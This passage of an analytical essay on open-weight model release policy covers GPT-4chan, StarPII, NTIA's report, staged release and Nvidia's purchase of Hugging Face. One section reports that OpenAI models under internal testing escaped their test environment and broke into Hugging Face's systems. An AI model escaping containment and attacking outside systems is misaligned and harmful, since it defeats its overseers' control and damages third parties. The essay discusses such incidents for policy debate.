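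Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then explained the company's first decision. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said that after "a lot of internal debate" the company had kept the model up. In return, the model's documentation and the video had to warn clearly about its problems, and visitors could no longer try the model on its page. Delangue thought the model would help researchers study the effects of such training data. He also pointed out that it had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

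The TruthfulQA result was weak support. The Gradient pointed out that all the models concerned, including GPT-4chan, did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning had probably made GPT-4chan forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, which would raise its score without making it more truthful.

Other users objected that switching off the box stopped people from trying one reply at a time, but anyone who downloaded the model could still generate thousands. They asked Hugging Face to take the files down until a gate was ready. The company was already developing an access gate for the Hub, and the dispute led it to release the feature early. Delangue announced that the company had "rushed" it out and turned it on for GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards Hugging Face disabled access altogether, indefinitely according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The notice on the model's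 page listed forbidden uses such as harassment and spam, but didn't explain why the gate had been insufficient.

By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times. When one user in the thread couldn't get past the new gate, another, Aspie96, posted links to a copy on GitHub and the Internet Archive. The 10,000-download rule that Hugging Face later described to NTIA would not have applied to a model with so few downloads, though Kilcher had documented this one.

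Others have since repeated the idea with newer models. *GPT4chan Series Release* announced two on the Hub, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model from the French company Mistral, although neither was trained on /pol/. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a closer remake, and its developer gated it for "verifiably legitimate researchers", much as Oakden-Rayner had suggested for the original.

### StarPII

StarPII raised a different problem because its purpose was to protect people. BigCode, Hugging Face's project with ServiceNow, needed to remove personal information from the code it was using to train StarCoder. It hired 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark names, email addresses, passwords, secret keys and similar data in 12,000 code samples, then trained StarPII on the results to detect such data.

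*StarCoder* (2023) reports scores that combine how much of the real information the detector found with how often its finds were correct. On secret keys, the best version scored about 70%, while simple pattern-matching scored under 7%. That accuracy made the detector useful for cleaning a dataset, and potentially for a thief searching public code for working keys.

BigCode therefore set the limits itself when it released the work. PromptLayer's *starpii*, a third-party summary, reports that the model's terms allow its use only for detecting personal information to remove from datasets. BigCode was stricter about the marked-up samples, which contain real people's details. According to the *BigCode Governance Card* (2023), researchers must apply for access, and the maintainers decide case by case. The form on BigCode's *PII dataset* requires applicants to promise not to share the data, and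 BigCode ignores incomplete applications. BigCode decided not to release a dataset of malicious code it had identified, even though security researchers might have found it useful.

StarPII supports Hugging Face's argument against a compute threshold better than anything in the company's 20-page submission. The detector is a fine-tuned version of a model with about 125 million parameters. BigCode trained that base model on roughly 400 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is over 300,000 times less than the executive order's threshold, but StarPII's developers still thought it needed limits because of what it does.

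BigCode considered misuse before releasing anything, and could choose separate terms for the model, the samples and the malicious code. With GPT-4chan, Hugging Face was reacting to a public argument, and changed its position twice within weeks while people kept downloading the model.

### What a platform can do after release

Hugging Face told NTIA that a well-run platform can respond flexibly when someone discovers a new risk. It can add a warning, steer users to a safer model, gate the model or remove the files, "drastically reducing availability". But removing GPT-4chan only made it harder to find. The model had already been downloaded 1,400 times, and a copy remained on the Internet Archive.

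Hugging Face acknowledged that updating or removing models shared by torrent often depends on other channels of communication and on action wherever people are using the model. The same is true of copies downloaded from the Hub. Hugging Face was right that API providers may be unwilling to withdraw a profitable model. But a provider that has kept the weights secure can end everyone's access by withdrawing the model, which a platform can't do once people have downloaded it.

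### How long holding back can work

Hugging Face also argued that holding back weights doesn't keep a capability scarce for long, because every recent prominent closed model had been followed by a comparable open one. Its main example was GPT-3, whose API it dated to 2021. BLOOM and Meta's OPT followed in 2022. When NTIA asked how long the gap usually is, the company gave no estimate and said that timelines vary with computing costs, access to data and other factors. It added that responsible open projects take longer because they deal with legal and ethical problems before release.

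The length of the gap between open-weight and closed models matters a great deal for staged release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (2026) estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

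OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. Suppose a leading developer followed the same schedule today with a model that is good at finding security flaws, starting with a few trusted security teams. If Epoch AI's gap held, anyone could download a similarly capable model by about the seventh month, so the last two months of restricted access would achieve little. The first six could still be valuable, because the security teams could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equivalent tool. A short gap is therefore a reason to plan each stage around a specific task rather than skip staging.

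The gap also depends on what developers release. It would grow if the few companies with the best open-weight models held them back for longer. A developer may be right that its release adds little risk because a similar model is already available, but that was not true of the first such release. Raschka's figures also suggest that the US government could do little about the overall gap alone, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been three months behind if American developers had stopped releasing weights.

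### NTIA's report

NTIA received 332 comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, and published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. It recommended that the government not restrict the weights of models then available. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency based this recommendation on marginal risk, so it set aside dangers that AI poses whether or not the weights are open.

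Instead of restrictions, NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence about risks, evaluate it and act on the results. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists standards, transparency and support for research among the ways to collect it. The proposal was close to what Hugging Face had asked for, but NTIA received 332 comments and may well have reached the same position without the company's help.

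The agency was more open than Hugging Face to future restrictions. It wanted the government to keep the option of limiting "certain classes of model weights" if the evidence changed. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models and that measuring marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult.

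The report only made recommendations, and the administration that had asked for it left office less than six months later. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. That July, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release weights.

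## What Delangue and Jernite have argued, and the replies

Clément Delangue and Yacine Jernite, who works on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, both argue for openness but also support some limits on it. Delangue endorsed gating and staged release in testimony to Congress, and Jernite endorsed gating in a newsletter written with eight colleagues.

### Gates and stages in 2023

In March 2023, Hugging Face published *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, which Jernite co-wrote. It rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of open releases because a model's effects depend so much on its context. It argued that more control over how people share and reuse models would let more people help develop them, with less risk of misuse. On this view, a gate can increase openness, since a developer who wouldn't post a model for everyone might still share it with people who apply.

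According to the newsletter, when users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face may make it less visible on the Hub, ask the author to gate it or make it private, or disable access. All of these steps come after release, and the newsletter doesn't discuss staged release.

Delangue testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives on 22 June 2023. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he acknowledged that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". He listed "gating access to artifacts" (models and datasets) among the company's safeguards, and recommended OpenRAIL licences as a way to enforce intended uses. In his spoken statement, printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his example of a technical safeguard was "staged releases" rather than gating. He didn't tell the committee which models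 need gating or staged release, or what a developer should find out before moving to the next stage.

Most of the testimony was about the benefits of openness. Delangue cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had used Meta's OPT to study watermarking, which marks AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. He was right that they needed access to a model. But Meta's licence for the largest version of OPT allowed only research, so the example supports giving weights to researchers first about as well as it supports openness.

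Delangue wanted Congress to regulate the final uses of AI in particular sectors, as it does with software. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, answered that for large general-purpose models, nobody may know enough in advance to list the dangerous uses. He wanted developers to test the largest models for misuse before open-sourcing them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Delangue replied that secrecy slows the United States more than China.

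That reply doesn't really answer Matheny, who asked for a test, not permanent secrecy. A model that passed could be as open as any other. Delangue's point about China is a better argument for keeping the tests short.

Representative Ted Lieu, who said he generally supported open source, asked how America could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue credited the country's lead to open science, particularly published papers such as *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind ChatGPT. Lieu doubted that companies could make money if they gave away their products, though he had no objection to open research. The distinction also matters for safety, because people who read a paper still have to train a model themselves, which takes money and skill, while people who download weights get the finished model. The history of open papers therefore only partly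 supports releasing weights.

Delangue also told Lieu that companies mostly want smaller, specialised models, since a bank's chatbot doesn't need to explain the meaning of life. If so, holding back a handful of the largest models for a few months would do most companies little harm, though Delangue didn't draw that conclusion himself.

### The Action Plan and Mythos

In its 2024 comments to NTIA, Hugging Face recommended gating as a way to widen access. In March 2025, Jernite, Solaiman and Avijit Ghosh submitted the company's response to the Trump White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan (Hugging Face, 2025). They argued that open models had matched or beaten closed ones on some tasks, and that organisations can investigate a system's security most thoroughly when its training data and methods are public. They also asked for public computing power for open projects. They didn't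 discuss gating or recommend staged release. Delangue's name isn't on the document.

Hugging Face's summary, *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), refers to "different levels of openness needed for different security requirements". The phrase concerns which systems an organisation should adopt. An organisation that needs extensive safety certification may want a model with public training data, while one handling secrets may need only weights it can run on computers cut off from outside networks. The phrase does not address who may download a model or when, so it is not support for graduated access. One omission also does not show that Jernite had stopped supporting gates.

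Delangue, Jernite and their colleague Margaret Mitchell wrote Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* in April 2026, just after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. The three argued that Mythos succeeded because of a whole system, including computing power, suitable training data and tools for probing and patching code. They thought others could build comparable systems, perhaps with smaller models, and that attackers would, so defenders needed open models and tools to have "the same class of capabilities attackers can reach for". They also wanted people to approve certain steps an AI agent takes, and thought this would work better if defenders could inspect the agent's software and records.

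They took no position on Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, or on gated and staged release in general. Their argument could support either side. If others will soon build comparable systems, restricting one model gains little time. But if the surrounding system matters as much as they argue, defenders can also do a lot with the smaller models they already have, and so lose less by waiting for the most capable ones.

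Part of their case rests on a comparison with open-source software, where many people can find a flaw, fix it and share the fix. That works because users want the fix, but an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a version with better safeguards.

### The July 2026 break-in

*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, *Time*, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face described its response in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before it knew which models were responsible.

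Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data, or the credentials mentioned in it, to another company.

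Perrigo wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But according to the company's disclosure, its monitoring system, which uses an unnamed language model, had flagged the intrusion before the company used GLM-5.2 to analyze it.

Supporters of open models quickly cited the case. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, presented it as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Hugging Face was more careful, advising other organisations to have a capable model they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident" but adding that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

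Hugging Face's narrower conclusion is the better one. Being refused help during an attack is a serious problem, and running GLM-5.2 locally solved it. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so the investigation didn't require a new release. Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, so defenders would still have had a useful model to run if developers had been releasing their most capable models in stages.

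API providers could also relax their safeguards for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI had started a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Users who verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID get "reduced friction" when they use OpenAI's models for security work (Willison, 2026). According to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026), OpenAI announced in April that it would expand the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention any attempt to use this programme, so the incident doesn't show whether vetted access works.

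ORF Middle East objects to vetting because whoever draws up a list of approved organisations can't anticipate who will be attacked next. Providers could partly solve this by approving security firms that respond to incidents, because those firms work for whoever has been attacked. But a firm using an API would still have to send sensitive data to the provider. To avoid that, it needs the weights, from either an open release or a gated one available to defenders. ORF Middle East thinks that for most countries and companies, open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near term.

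Even then, someone has to pay for the hardware. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked what smaller companies should do if they lack Hugging Face's processors. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four "sparks", apparently meaning Nvidia's small desktop computers. Many companies could afford those, but they would need to set them up before an attack.

The break-in is weak evidence against open weights as well, because the models responsible belonged to OpenAI, which had kept control of the weights. Perrigo reported that many people still saw it as a sign that worse attacks would come once open-weight models caught up. They have a point, since OpenAI could at least change or shut down its own models afterwards.

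### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after the disclosure, a group of technology companies published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Its immediate cause was the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 organisations among the signatories, which included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

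Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He denied ever supporting a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

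Amodei instead proposed requiring developers to test every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks open weights can be riskier because developers lose control of them, but he wants to use test results to decide whether a particular open model is too dangerous.

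Amodei's best argument against the letter concerns biology. The letter's signatories claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The April post by Delangue, Jernite and Mitchell doesn't address this, because it is about cybersecurity. A company can use an open model to find a flaw in its software and fix it the same week, but a hospital that has the same model as an attacker still has to wait for a vaccine.

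Amodei and Hugging Face both want more evaluation, and neither wants a ban on open weights. But Amodei wants a compulsory test of capability, while Hugging Face asked the government in 2024 for voluntary reporting and for rules based on use. Delangue had told Congress much the same. Hugging Face's complaint that computing power is a poor guide to a model's abilities doesn't apply to a test that measures those abilities directly, although regulators would still need a way to decide which models to test.

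The same test could also affect open and closed models very differently. The developer of a closed model can pass by showing that its safeguards and monitoring work. An open model has to be safe even after somebody removes its safeguards, so a realistic test would start by removing them. Masnick (2026) put this complaint more harshly in the title of a Techdirt article, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, which continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." That goes too far, because the exemption for less capable models would presumably cover nearly everything on the Hub. For the few most capable open-weight models, though, a strict test could amount to a ban until somebody finds safeguards that survive further training. Amodei mentions research on such safeguards but doesn't claim that it has solved the problem.

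He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so it would need China's agreement. Without that agreement, a developer outside the United States could publish an untested model that people everywhere could download. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has an interest in it too.

### Thinking Machines' case for stages

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made a more detailed case for staged release on 31 July. It had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and it shares Hugging Face's concern that a few developers could end up with most of the expertise. But in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it called releasing weights indiscriminately unsafe, and proposed that developers look at two things before each step:

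- the model itself, including which harmful tasks it can complete and what happens if someone removes its safeguards
- the state of society's defences, such as whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress

A developer might begin with monitored API access, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, or give vetted defenders access ahead of others. It would widen access only when the evidence supported it, but would have to move through the stages quickly or the defenders' work would be out of date. Better defences could later make it safe to release a model that is too risky to release today, even if the model itself had not changed.

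The company applied part of this to Inkling. Its staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and skills, for misuse, and for harmful responses to text, images and audio. They then fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous someone could make them. Four outside organisations ran their own tests, covering subjects including weapons, self-harm and attempts to escape human control. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

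This is marginal risk again, and it has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer could truthfully report a small increase, but after ten releases the total increase could be large. Thinking Machines partly guards against this by treating the comparison as insufficient on its own and also considering whether a model makes harmful abilities easier to use. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities, of the kind Amodei's tests could provide, would guard against it better.

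Thinking Machines' position is close to the 2023 newsletter's rejection of "all-or-nothing" releases, and to Delangue's mention of staged releases that June. The main difference is that Hugging Face mostly acts on models that authors have already posted, while Thinking Machines wants developers to gather evidence before posting them. The two approaches are reasonably compatible, since a developer could use the Hub's gate for one of the later stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiered release of weights, and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself.

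However, Thinking Machines leaves each decision to the developer. A company that wants publicity or customers may decide sooner than an outsider would that the evidence supports the next stage. Amodei's compulsory tests would check this, and staged access could provide the practical experience that tests before release can't.

### Commercial interests and the Nvidia purchase

Most of the companies in this dispute would profit if their position prevailed. Hugging Face's business depends on developers posting models and people using them. At the 2023 hearing, a partner from the investment firm Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, sat on the panel with Delangue and also praised open source. On the other side, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers benefit from scrutiny of their open competitors. David Sacks,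 an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out rivals. Amodei denies that he aims to protect Anthropic from competition.

None of this makes their arguments wrong, but statements that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight. Examples include Delangue's admission about malicious actors, Hugging Face's refusal to use the break-in as an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and Thinking Machines' warning against releasing open weights indiscriminately, which it made just after releasing some itself.

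Nvidia's interest became more direct on 3 September 2026, when it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells processors that many people use to run open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had co-written the July letter. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that Delangue had approached Nvidia about Hugging Face's future. Huang promised that the Hub would remain open to models from every developer, that users could choose their own cloud services and hardware, and that nobody would need Nvidia's processors to build or deploy models through the Hub.

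These promises address the fear that Nvidia will favour its own products. They don't cover gates, licences or the rules for removing dangerous models, although Huang listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and datasets to the Hub, so after the sale Hugging Face's moderators would be judging their owner's models. In 2024 Hugging Face described an independent organisation granting access to sensitive material, a role it would find harder to fill under Nvidia's ownership. The purchase prompted a Justice Department inquiry and was still pending in December 2026.
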